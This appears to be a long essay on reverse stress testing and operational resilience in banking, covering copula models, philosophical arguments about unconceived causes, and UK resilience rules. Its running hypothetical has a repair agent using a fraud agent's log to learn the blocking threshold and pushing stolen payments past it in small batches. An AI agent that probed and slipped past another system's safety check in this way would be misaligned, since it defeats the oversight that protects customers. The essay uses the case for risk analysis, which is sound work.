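Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, found a case of this in a bank's data. They had daily exchange rates from August 2008 to June 2020 and the bank's internal model valuations of three currency portfolios. In one portfolio, which held five currencies, large losses came with rises in the Canadian and Australian dollars on some days and with falls on others. Losses that came with falls were less common and occurred mostly between December 2015 and February 2016 and between March and June 2020.

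The modellers described each factor's own behaviour separately from the links between factors, which they modelled with a copula. A vine copula builds those links from pairs, so one pair of currencies can crash together while another hardly interacts. It is much more flexible than a single correlation matrix and can extrapolate beyond the losses on record, but it requires more choices. Six variables, here five currencies and a loss, can be arranged in 23,040 different vines. Modellers usually build one step by step, starting with the strongest links.

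When Zhou and Nolde pooled all the days, their method returned a scenario close to the more common pattern and did not reveal the other. The method of Glasserman and colleagues averaged days from both patterns, so its scenario lay between the two, though much closer to the common one. The estimated loss in that scenario was below the target.

Zhou and Nolde noticed the second route in scatter plots before they ran the search, though it might well have surprised a risk manager who had seen only the pooled answer. They then split the data into two groups and looked for the likeliest loss in each. The computer calculated both scenarios well enough after people had identified that there were two.

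Separate routes also make the search harder. Most algorithms start from a guess and improve it in small steps, so they can settle on one route and never reach a better one. The usual remedy is to repeat the search from many starting points. For a portfolio of 18 currencies, Zhou and Nolde ran their search from ten sets of starting points and kept the best result.

Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, propose finding the likeliest failure scenario and then collecting every other one that is nearly as likely. To make the list short enough for a committee, they start with the likeliest scenario and repeatedly add the one farthest from all those already chosen. They suggest stopping at five to twelve scenarios. This seems the best answer to the problem so far, because it gives the committee distinct scenarios to discuss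 instead of small variations on one.

### Geopolitics, copper and bonds

Hurlin and colleagues designed their method with the European Central Bank's 2026 exercise in mind. Their scenarios combine ordinary economic variables with an index of geopolitical tension, such as one that counts newspaper articles about war and terrorism. A formula converts each scenario into the chance that companies in each sector default and the share of the debt that the bank would then lose. The model uses these to calculate the bank's losses and its CET1 ratio. The researchers then search for the most likely scenario that pushes the ratio below a chosen level. A useful variation is to fix the level of tension and work out what else would have to go wrong.

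The paper contains no data, so there is no scenario yet to judge. Its search considers only scenarios in which geopolitical tension rises, so every result will involve geopolitics, even if the most likely way for a bank to fail has nothing to do with it. That suits an exercise about geopolitical risk, but the results would not be evidence that geopolitics is the main danger.

Hurlin and colleagues also set the failure level incorrectly. The central bank asked about a fall of at least 300 basis points, which would take a bank's CET1 ratio from 14% to 11%. They reduce the ratio by 3% of its value, which takes it only to 13.58%. A search with that target would return scenarios far too mild for the exercise.

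A subtler problem is that their plausibility score depends on the number of factors in the model. The score is the probability that all the factors together land at least as far from the average as the chosen scenario does. For the first lender example, at distance 2.77, it is about 2%. Adding eight factors that have no effect on the lender raises the score to about 66%, although the distance stays the same and the chance of failure remains about 0.3%. Breuer and colleagues had tried to remove this dependence, which makes the score unsafe for comparing banks whose models have different numbers of factors.

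In *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience*, Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues (2025) used United Nations trade records from 2018 to 2024 to estimate the most probable way for the United States to lose 5%, 20% or 50% of its copper wire imports. Their formula is the linear one derived above with every weight equal to one, since the total loss is the sum of what each supplier fails to deliver. They applied it first to the countries that sell wire to the United States, then to those countries' suppliers, and so on back through refined and unrefined copper to ore.

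For a 50% loss, the likeliest scenario had Canada supplying about 85,000 tonnes less wire and Mexico about 9,000 tonnes less. This was expected, as Canada is the largest supplier, and Smith and colleagues note that the result agrees with earlier research. They found the ore results less obvious, because Chile is the main source of ore in their network but the largest predicted losses came from Brazil, Turkey and Spain. They conclude that many small suppliers faltering together can do as much harm as the failure of a dominant one.

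The quantities make that conclusion doubtful. In the same 50% scenario, Brazil loses about 180 tonnes of ore, while Canada loses 85,000 tonnes of wire. The trade records show no imports of refined copper into Canada for making wire, perhaps because Canada refines its own, so the backward search can't trace Canada's loss any further. The surprising pattern in ore therefore describes only the small part of the loss that could be traced back to ore.

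Smith and colleagues write that their method is not "limited by the imagination of what could go wrong", and nobody had to imagine a strike or a tariff to get its answer. But the answer lists only countries and tonnages, so somebody still has to think of why Canada's exports would halve. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they assume past trade contains everything relevant, and that geopolitical events could change the relationships the model relies on.

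Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, show how strongly those past relationships can drive a result. Their method starts from a shock to one type of asset and computes the most likely moves in the others. This makes it closer to a forward stress test with the missing details filled in than to reverse testing as they describe it, which is a search that starts from a loss. They used five years of data on European and American shares, European and emerging-market government bonds, and an Italian interest rate.

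In one test, Sparviero and Viola made European government bonds fall by 11% over 58 trading days, to match conditions between August and October 2022. In the median simulation, European shares rose by 12% and American shares by 11%. These gains follow the correlations in the sample, so they did not startle Sparviero and Viola, though they would startle many investors. The range of outcomes also widened, and in the worst 5% of simulations American shares fell by at least 34%. Still, if bonds and shares fall together next time, as they can when interest rates rise, the median simulation will mislead investors about the direction of shares. Sparviero and Viola observe that correlations change in a crisis and recommend estimating them from similar periods, which leaves fewer observations.

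### Comparing the answers with what happened

A surprising scenario is only useful if something like it can happen, and few of these papers test whether it can. Friedman, Huang and Huang (2010), in *Finding Stress Scenarios that Get the Job Done*, tested this for the credit risk of single borrowers. They generated small sets of severe but plausible scenarios and compared them with what later happened. On some measures, their scenarios were closer to the actual events than those from earlier methods. This is evidence that better mathematics can improve the search, although the comparison included only computed scenarios and none chosen by a committee.

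Glasserman and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they re-examined a ranking of financial firms by how far their shares fell on the market's worst days. Like their search, the ranking averaged what happened when losses were large. Its data ran from June 2006 to June 2007, just before the crisis. AIG, the American insurer that became central to the crisis, ranked 100th. The top 50 firms were hardly distinguishable statistically, but nearly all of them ranked above AIG with high confidence. Glasserman and colleagues attributed AIG's position to the limits of share prices as a measure of risk to the whole system. The likeliest route to a crisis, computed from the same prices, would probably not have passed through AIG.

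## The sceptics' case that a backward search finds only causes someone has conceived

A committee can search only what its members know, and a computer can search only the risk factors and formulas people have given it. Sceptics think this limits reverse stress testing however good the committee or the computer is. Philosophers of science developed their argument to question how far anyone should trust scientific theories, so part of the work is to see how much of it applies to banks and AI systems.

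### Reasoning from a failure to its cause

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word abduction for reasoning from an outcome to a hypothesis that would explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives its form. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

A reverse stress test has almost the same form. For the bank with $30 billion of mortgage securities, C is the failure of the bank, and A might be that the securities have lost 27% of their value and the insurer cannot pay. If A were true, the failure would be a matter of course, so the board has reason to take A seriously. The main difference is that nobody has observed C. An accident investigator who suspects a cracked wing can inspect it, but an assumed failure leaves no evidence to inspect, so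 the board can judge its hypotheses only by how likely they seem.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that Peirce's pattern of abduction can't produce new ideas, although Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". The hypothesis A already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference begins. *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation* likewise notes that the pattern leaves out how people arrive at their hypotheses. If Peirce were right, reasoning backward from a failure would itself produce new causes, which is roughly what supervisors hoped for.

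Generating hypotheses and choosing among them are separate tasks. Peirce used the word "abduction" for both, according to The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce. Philosophers now mostly use it for justifying a hypothesis that someone already has, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on abduction. They often call this "inference to the best explanation".

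The methods described in the earlier sections mostly select among possible causes. The FSA told firms to narrow a wide range of events to the most likely ones, and the modellers rank scenarios by probability density. People generate the possibilities earlier, when they list the events or pick the risk factors. A computer can return a combination of factors that nobody had proposed, but it can't add a new factor.

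Peirce supposed that good hypotheses come from an instinct for guessing right, fallible but better than chance, much as animals have an instinct for finding food. Experienced bankers may well have a similar instinct for recessions, but it is harder to believe that anyone has one for a group of AI agents that started working together last month.

### The best of a bad lot

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, restates the argument. People can compare only the explanations they have thought of. Even if the best explanation of the evidence is, in general, the right one, the best they have thought of could still be wrong, because the best overall may not be among them. Anyone who believes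 the best candidate must therefore also assume that the truth is probably among the candidates, and comparing them with one another can't establish that.

The problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose a board has five explanations for a failure, and there is a 40% chance that the true one is among them. If the favourite is as likely as the other four put together, it has only a 20% chance of being true, even though it looks like a clear winner.

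Philosophers have either conceded that inference to the best explanation needs reformulating or argued that the objection itself is mistaken. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, calls the first kind of reply revisionary and the second reactionary. Schupbach (2013) gives a reactionary reply in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, arguing that if the objection is a serious problem for this kind of inference, it is a serious problem for every kind, and that it faults the inference for failing at something it was never meant to do. That may be a fair defence of the inference, but it doesn't help a bank much, because a bank whose list omits the cause of its next crisis is exposed whichever step in the reasoning is at fault.

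*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) reformulates the rule instead. Under the new version, people must have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations before they may infer anything, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. This would be a useful test for a firm. A mortgage lender with a century of records could perhaps explain why its list of causes of credit losses is nearly complete. The payments company with the fraud agent and the repair agent could not do so for its own list unless it had watched the two agents work together for a long time.

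### Unconceived alternatives

Van Fraassen argued only that people lack a reason to think the explanations they have conceived include the true one. Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), gave historical reasons to think the true one is often missing.

Stanford's argument starts from eliminative inference, in which scientists rule out every rival to a theory and accept what remains. Such inferences pervade science, as Konstantinou notes in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (2022), a seminar handout on Stanford's book. They are reliable only if the scientists have considered all the plausible rivals. The physicist Pierre Duhem had the same worry a century before Stanford, asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

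The next premise, as Votsis summarises it in a review of the book, is that scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of alternatives which the available evidence supported roughly as well as the theories of the day. Later scientists accepted some of those alternatives, so they were serious ones. Stanford then argues that today's scientists are probably in the same position. If so, current fundamental theories have serious alternatives that nobody has thought of, and eliminating known rivals is poor evidence that those theories are true.

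Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, the parent's features produce the child's. Darwin does not seem to have considered that both might have a common cause, hereditary material that passes from generation to generation and builds each body anew. August Weismann had such a theory by the 1890s, but he assumed that the material is divided up as an embryo grows, so that each kind of cell ends up with only the part it needs. Biologists now accept that nearly every cell keeps the full set and uses some of it, a possibility that Weismann apparently missed.

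It is difficult to show that someone never had an idea, rather than never wrote it down. But these biologists were among the best of their time, and they worked on heredity for years, much longer than a bank spends on a stress test.

### The argument applied to stress tests

For reverse stress testing, the argument would run like this:

1. A reverse stress test returns only scenarios that somebody has proposed, or that a computer can build from factors somebody has listed.
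2. Ranking those scenarios tells the firm nothing about the ones that are missing.
3. Analysts' lists have often left out the cause of a later failure.
4. So a firm that has dealt with every scenario on its list still has little reason to feel safe from the others.

The first premise is close to a truism, and the second is van Fraassen's point. The third needs a record like the one Stanford compiled. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) provides part of such a record, a collection of dangers that experts had overlooked or misjudged.

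At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core because their control cables ran too close together. Dams and levees gave people a false sense of security, so they built on the flood plain. Floods became rarer, but each one did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. Farmers and governments were widely using the insecticide DDT before scientists had considered its side effects.

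The third premise is therefore clearly true, but only DDT much resembles Stanford's cases. Engineers at Browns Ferry knew about fires and knew where the cables were. They had not noticed the combination, but they would have seen the danger as soon as somebody described it. Construction behind the levees was an unmodelled reaction, like those that banks left out before 2008. The record shows that analysts' lists are usually incomplete, but it gives much less support to the claim that the analysts could not have completed them. A sceptic needs that claim to argue that a backward search is limited in principle and not just badly done.

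### Whether known parts make the search easier

Stanford wrote about fundamental theories, which describe things that nobody could inspect directly at the time. A bank or a payments system is different because the people who built it have a list of its parts and can work through how those parts might fail together.

For unnoticed combinations I think, as most engineers would, that this reply largely succeeds.

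The cause of the failure already follows from things the firm knows, so a thorough search can find it. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A team could discuss every pair in a week or two, and a computer could simulate the sets of three. There are over a million combinations of all sizes, but analysts who start from the failure can discard any that could not produce it.

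Unmodelled reactions are harder, because a list of parts records what each component is but leaves out much of what it does when the others change. At the payments company, both agents and their instructions were on the list. Suppose the analysts start from "nobody can be paid" and somebody suggests a two-minute network fault. They check it against last month's recorded traffic and conclude that a fault so short is harmless. They have rejected the true cause, which is a serious failure of the test, but not one caused by a lack of imagination. If they ran the two agents together, they would probably see the loop within the hour.

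The reply is weakest for unconceived mechanisms, because a list of parts describes each part by its intended use. The company's list would have included the fraud agent's log only as a record, but the repair agent used it as a guide to the blocking threshold. Agents built on language models can read almost anything and try steps that nobody specified, so a complete list of parts could still omit many uses. In this respect, a group of such agents is more like the fundamental science that Stanford discusses than like a bridge.

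### Whether one sufficient cause is enough

Van Fraassen and Stanford were concerned with whether a theory is true. A reverse stress test has a more modest aim, since the failure hasn't happened and has no true cause yet. The analysts need only find something that would be enough to cause it. The bank with the mortgage securities has found a combination that would make it fail, even if it has missed many other ways it could fail.

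This seems right, and it means the sceptic can accept a board's finding that a particular failure could sink the firm, but not the conclusion that fixing it makes the firm safe. Firms can hardly avoid judging how safe they are overall, because the UK rule has them compare the risk of failure with their risk appetite. If the routes to failure on a firm's list have a combined chance of 1% a year, the risk of failure is at least 1%, but the firm will be tempted to treat 1% as the total.

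A defender could add that a remedy often covers causes nobody named, as borrowing arranged in advance with the central bank does. Such remedies act on an effect that many causes share, so they also help with unnoticed combinations. They are less dependable with reactions, because the remedy itself can change how people behave. A levee holds back water from any storm, including one nobody forecast, but it can also change where people build their houses.

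A backward search can help a firm prepare for a mechanism nobody has conceived if that mechanism ends in the failure the firm assumed. Suppose the payments company sets up a manual channel that staff can open whenever payments stop. The channel will work whether payments stop because the two agents fall into their loop or for a reason nobody has thought of. But when the repair agent's small batches carry stolen money past the fraud agent, payments don't stop, every screen looks normal and nobody opens the manual channel. A backward search has to start from a failure someone has named, and an unconceived mechanism may end in a different one.

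### Leaving room for the unknown

Analysts could also admit that their list is incomplete by adding an entry for all other causes and giving it a probability, such as 30%. The probabilities of the named causes would then at least no longer add up to 100%. Nobody can calculate a loss for this entry or design a remedy for it, but a board that saw it might decide to hold more capital or move more slowly.

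This works only if people make the entry about the right size. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether they do in a 1978 experiment, which Slovic and colleagues describe in their later paper. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches back to its possible causes. The failure was a car that would not start, delaying a trip by at least a minute. The full tree had six main branches, for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. Each branch listed more specific faults, and a seventh entry read "all other problems".

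One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each entry. If those with the shortened trees had noticed what was missing, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The psychologists later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

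| Group | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People who could see the removed branches gave them 39 percentage points of the probability. In the first student group, which couldn't see them, only about 6 of those points moved to "other". The rest went to the branches still on the page, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people largely overlooked the missing branches, and that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omission as the students. Their own figures suggest a larger gap between the two. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability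 to "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so the difference could be partly luck.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged cars less likely overall to fail to start. A reverse stress test avoids this effect while it assumes the failure, but the effect could return as soon as the board lists a few causes and asks how likely they are.

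Drivers already know about ignition trouble and the other causes removed from the diagram, so none of them was an unconceived mechanism. The experiment shows that people fail to allow for causes they know about when somebody else has left them out. The same error could affect unnoticed combinations, but it is easy to correct, because adding the missing branch restores its probability. The problem is worse for the catch-all entry, because people who leave too little room for causes they would recognise at once are unlikely to leave enough for causes they can't imagine.

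Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford University the case of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. One of the three was appendicitis, which doctors already know to consider in such a case.

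The wording affected decisions too. When 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache, 32% recommended a brain scan if the description named five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% if it named sinusitis alone.

### What later work did to the fault-tree result

Later researchers mostly accepted the effect but disagreed about its cause. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested the "out of sight, out of mind" explanation against two others: that people are unsure which faults belong in which category, and that they trust the tree to be reasonably complete.

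*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposed a simpler explanation, that people start by dividing the probability evenly among whatever entries they see, then adjust too little for what they know. Five studies supported this. Even top experts in decision analysis showed the bias, although it was smaller when people knew more about the subject.

This explanation weakens the 1978 result, because it implies that the students with the full tree were biased as well. Their answers were the standard for what "other" should have been, and nobody compared either set of answers with a count of real breakdowns. (The mechanics who saw the full tree did give the same entries a similar total, 44% against the students' 47%, which is some reassurance.)

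But an even split can't fully explain the gap. Students who knew nothing about cars and divided the probability equally would have given the three removed branches and "other" four-sevenths of it together with the full tree, and "other" a quarter with the pruned one, a gap of 32 points. The actual gaps were 33 and 38 points, and these students plainly knew something about cars, since they thought a flat battery five times as likely as mischief. Something else must have added to the gap, and forgetting causes that weren't listed is a good candidate.

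The even-split effect was somewhat weaker than in the original studies when Ding and Feldman repeated four of them with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. In one example of the effect, people asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week give a higher probability than people asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday, because the first question suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Ding and Feldman found the effect in most of the judgments they tested, but found no consistent support for it in people's choices between two options. They did not repeat the fault-tree experiment.

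Knowledge helps, as the mechanics' figures suggested. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. It also reports that people asked for many further reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people asked for only a few. The first group found the task difficult and took that as a sign that other causes were rare. A committee that has struggled to find its twelfth cause may likewise mistake its own lack of ideas for evidence that few causes remain.

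Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking a broad category into more specific ones. In a reverse stress test, analysts could replace "all other causes" with entries such as "two ordinary faults in the same hour", "another firm responds by selling" and "an agent uses a record in a way nobody intended". The first two would prompt people to look for combinations and reactions they can recognise. The third covers what the repair agent did with the fraud agent's log, and someone could write it down without having thought of the log.

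So the sceptic has to concede that a cause can be unconceived in its details and still belong to a kind that people have conceived. But the more an entry covers, the less useful it is for deciding what to do. An engineer at a company with 4,000 logs would still have to guess which one to read first.

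## The resilience case for limiting harm whatever the cause

An engineer may never find the one log in 4,000 that matters, but the engineer's company can still work out how long its customers could manage without payments and prepare to restore them within that time. Advocates of resilience would start there, because a fire, a hacker, a faulty update or a loop between two AI agents could each stop payments, and in every case customers would need them back soon. A firm might therefore do better to set a limit on the harm it can accept, and practise staying below it, than to keep adding possible causes to a list.

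UK regulators have based rules on this idea. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* says firms must have robust plans to deliver important services "no matter the disruption". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) opened the discussion in 2018 and published its final policy, *PS6/21*, in 2021. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and how markets operate, has parallel rules.

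### The steps in the UK rules

A firm begins by listing its important business services. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines these as services that a firm provides to outsiders and whose disruption could threaten the firm's safety and soundness or, for some firms, the stability of the UK financial system. Making payments would count, while payroll would belong in the plan only if an important service depends on it.

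For each service, the board approves an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption the firm may allow. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm can add another measure, such as the number of delayed payments. The PRA sets the limit at the point where further disruption would endanger the firm or the financial system, while the FCA also considers intolerable harm to customers. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm that looks after securities for asset managers judges that six hours of disruption would harm its clients and eight would threaten the firm itself. It improves its systems enough to meet the six-hour limit, so it also meets the eight-hour one.

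When the firm sets a tolerance, it must assume that a disruption will happen and ignore the cause and the probability. A director who finds outages far-fetched therefore has nothing to object to at this stage, much as in a reverse stress test. (The director can still argue for a longer tolerance, since nobody knows exactly when harm becomes intolerable.)

The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service requires, including those its suppliers provide. Finally, it tests whether it could stay within each tolerance during "severe but plausible" disruptions. The PRA wants these tests to focus on response and recovery, and leaves prevention to other work. It accepts paper exercises, simulations and tests on live systems, provided a live test carries no material risk of causing an outage.

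Firms had until 31 March 2022 to identify their services, set tolerances and begin mapping and testing. They had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within the tolerances.

Somebody still has to think of a scenario to test, and a board that called a crash implausible could say the same about a day without its cloud provider, the company whose data centres it rents. The PRA's method reduces this problem because a firm can describe a scenario by what is missing. "The cloud provider is unavailable for eight hours" covers a fire, a hack and a bankruptcy without anyone having to name them. The firm can make a test harsher by removing more resources or by removing them for longer, and the FCA's *Operational resilience* recommends increasing both in steps. It can also work through its map of resources, removing each one in turn and then each pair, provided the map includes them all.

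The PRA also tells firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance, because managers and supervisors learn from knowing when a firm can't stay within it. This is nearly a reverse stress test, with a breached tolerance in place of a failed bank. So advocates of resilience still work backward from a failure, but they look for missing resources, which are much easier to list than causes.

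The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, addresses many of the same issues for digital systems. The UK rules also cover the loss of staff or buildings. EU law specifies more of what firms must do, such as keeping a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and reporting major incidents. Firms that the authorities select must also commission simulated attacks on their systems at least every three years. The UK regulators leave more of the method to each firm and judge the firm mainly by whether it can stay within its tolerances.

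### A payments service with a four-hour limit

Suppose the payments company with the fraud agent and the repair agent handles 50,000 payments an hour on an ordinary day and 120,000 an hour on payday. (All the figures are invented.) The company decides that payments may stop for at most four hours, and that one incident may delay at most 240,000 of them. On an ordinary day it would reach the time limit first. On payday it would reach the limit on delayed payments after two hours, which is a good reason for the PRA to insist that tolerances apply at peak times.

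The company's map starts with the cloud provider that runs the payment system, but it must also include the fraud agent, because the agent has to approve every payment. The PRA gives the similar example of a trade that needs clearance from the risk department. If clearance stops, trading stops, so the clearance process is part of the service. When the company maps the fraud agent's own suppliers, it discovers that the agent's developer rents the same data centres that the payment system runs in. One outage would stop both the payment system and the fraud agent. The company found this unnoticed combination without considering what might cause an outage.

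In the first test, the company loses those data centres. Staff take 20 minutes to confirm the problem, 40 to decide to move and 80 to start the payment system in another region. The total of two hours and 20 minutes is well within tolerance on an ordinary day but 20 minutes too long on payday. The company could fix this by letting the duty manager order the move without a meeting.

In the second test, only the fraud agent is missing. A simple set of rules takes over and clears 70% of the traffic by approving small payments to familiar recipients. The other 30% waits. Even on payday the backlog grows by only 36,000 payments an hour, so the company has six hours and 40 minutes before it reaches its limit, whatever caused the agent to fail.

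The trouble starts when the fraud agent returns and the repair agent resends the whole backlog at once, which puts the two agents back in their loop. If the company ran the test on paper, somebody would write "fraud agent restored, backlog cleared" and the company would pass. Staff would see the payments stop if the company ran both agents in a realistic copy of the system.

Recovery is a likely time for this sort of failure, because systems restart together with backlogs to clear. A firm that rehearses recovery with its real agents can therefore find an unmodelled reaction without looking for it. This is a substantial benefit of a method that was not designed to find causes, but a paper exercise would not provide it.

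### What supervisors found, and the CrowdStrike outage

A year after the 2025 deadline, the FCA reviewed firms' annual resilience self-assessments and reported strong engagement and good progress (*Operational resilience*, 2026). Firms had invested in standby data centres and in back-ups that nobody can alter, and some had run joint tests with their suppliers. But the FCA also recognised that many firms would find it hard to stay within tolerance during a severe cyber attack or a significant outage at a supplier. That is a large exception, since the FCA itself says firms should plan for events like the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare.

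The FCA also wanted firms to identify when a disruption would harm consumers and when it would affect the market, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026). In *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), the law firm Covington advises firms to check that their maps include every critical resource and outside supplier, and that mapping and testing inform each other. A firm will not test for the loss of a supplier that is missing from its map.

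Problems at third parties were the leading cause of the operational incidents that firms reported between 2022 and 2023, according to the FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed computers around the world. Malware played no part, according to Morgan Lewis' *CrowdStrike IT disruption* (2024). BCI's *Crisis plans against third-parties* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million and the losses at between $540 million and $1.08 billion. That range may include only insured losses, in which case the full cost was higher.

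FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos* reports the FCA's finding that firms that had mapped their suppliers in detail responded more effectively to the outage, as did those with communication plans and clear contracts. This is decent evidence for the resilience view, since none of those preparations required predicting a bad security update. It is not conclusive, because a well-run firm probably both maps its suppliers carefully and restarts its computers quickly, so the mapping may explain only part of the better response.

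The FCA now uses the outage as an example of a severe but plausible scenario. It is hard to know how many boards would have called it plausible in June 2024, before it happened. A firm can set a tolerance without judging which scenarios are plausible, but it needs that judgment to choose its tests.

Faulty updates may well become more common. AI models now find software flaws so quickly that firms have to install many more fixes, with less time to test each one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) gives the example of the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose May 2026 update covered 26 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. The Bank expects the extra patching to cause more errors and outages even if defenders stay ahead of attackers.

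More than nine in ten bank executives told KPMG (2026) that they could withstand a large-scale AI disruption. Yet around half had run only one test for it, and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG advises companies on risk, so it has some interest in finding them unprepared, but the gap between confidence and testing is wide enough to be worrying even if the survey exaggerates it.

### When many firms need the same fallback

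Each firm sets its own tolerances. If ten payments companies use one cloud provider and all of them stop for three hours at once, every one of them stays within a four-hour limit, although their customers have nobody else to turn to. A tolerance also applies to a single disruption. A company could stop for three hours every week, or 156 hours a year, without ever breaching it. (Supervisors would presumably step in under some other rule long before that.)

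The companies may also be relying on the same remedy. Suppose each of the ten plans to move to a second cloud provider, and each passes its own test. If the second provider has room for only four of them, the other six will fail in a real outage. The companies have made the fixed-reaction assumption in their recovery plans, because they assume other customers will stay where they are. In the Bank of England's worst case, suppliers can't support all their affected clients at the same time. Cash is a useful backup when digital payments fail, but many people turn to it at once. There was a mild example on the morning of the CrowdStrike outage, when the cash-machine provider Link reported a spike in withdrawals, as FStech notes.

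Firms' defensive moves can also spread a disruption. A bank that disconnects from a hacked counterparty protects itself but also stops payments between them. If many banks do the same, they could interrupt more payments than the hacker did. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* reports that a 2024 test drew attention to part of this interaction failure. The Bank concluded that firms need to understand what disconnection involves so they can keep some connections to payment and settlement systems open.

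An outage can even lead to the loss of confidence that UK banks take as the endpoint of a reverse stress test. In *Speech and panel at the KPMG and Fitch Ratings London Banking Summit*, Oakes described how a bank that can't make payments may miss a margin call (a demand for more collateral), and worried customers may then withdraw their money.

Resilient firms may not add up to a resilient system, because some weaknesses exist only in the system as a whole, according to a policy text distributed by PublicNow (2024). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the entire system, therefore sets its own tolerance for payments and settlement. It revised that tolerance after a test in 2022. A system-wide limit is the right response to ten companies stopping at once, but no single firm can ensure the system meets it.

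The UK has also started to supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The first four companies designated, with effect from 13 July 2026, were cloud providers: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

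No company whose main business is building AI models is on the list. Google and Microsoft build or sell them, but supervisors oversee only the specific services that the financial system depends on. The Treasury expects the list to stay short. The AI developer behind the payments company's fraud filter would probably not be on it, even if dozens of other firms used the same filter. The Bank of England has asked how much resilience to expect from suppliers below the threshold, and has warned that firms may come to rely on a handful of AI developers for their cyber defences, creating another shared dependency.

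### Wrong answers without an outage

Taking a resource away is a poor test of what happens when it stays in place but works badly. When the repair agent's small batches let stolen payments through, nobody starts counting the four hours. On paper, the UK rules cover this case. Under the PRA's guidance, a service is outside its tolerance if it keeps running without enough integrity, meaning that people can't rely on its data or results. The PRA adds that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it with data the firm can't trust.

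In a 2022 Bank of England test, providers and users of a UK retail payments scheme had to work out what would happen if the scheme's data became corrupted. One lesson the Bank drew was that firms should plan to reduce the harm directly, for instance by giving customers credit, as well as finding another way to send the payment. Credit helps whatever has corrupted the data, but firms can offer it only after somebody notices the corruption.

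The payments company could set a second tolerance of no more than 2,000 stolen payments let through in one incident. If one in every thousand payments the agents let through is stolen, 50 stolen payments get through each hour on an ordinary day, and the company breaches the limit after 40 hours. Suppose staff check 500 randomly chosen payments a day and recognise every stolen one they see. In 40 hours they check about 833 payments and have about a 57% chance (1 − 0.999⁸³³) of seeing at least one stolen payment. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 1,800 a day. Real staff would miss some stolen payments, though customers who noticed money leaving their accounts would also complain.

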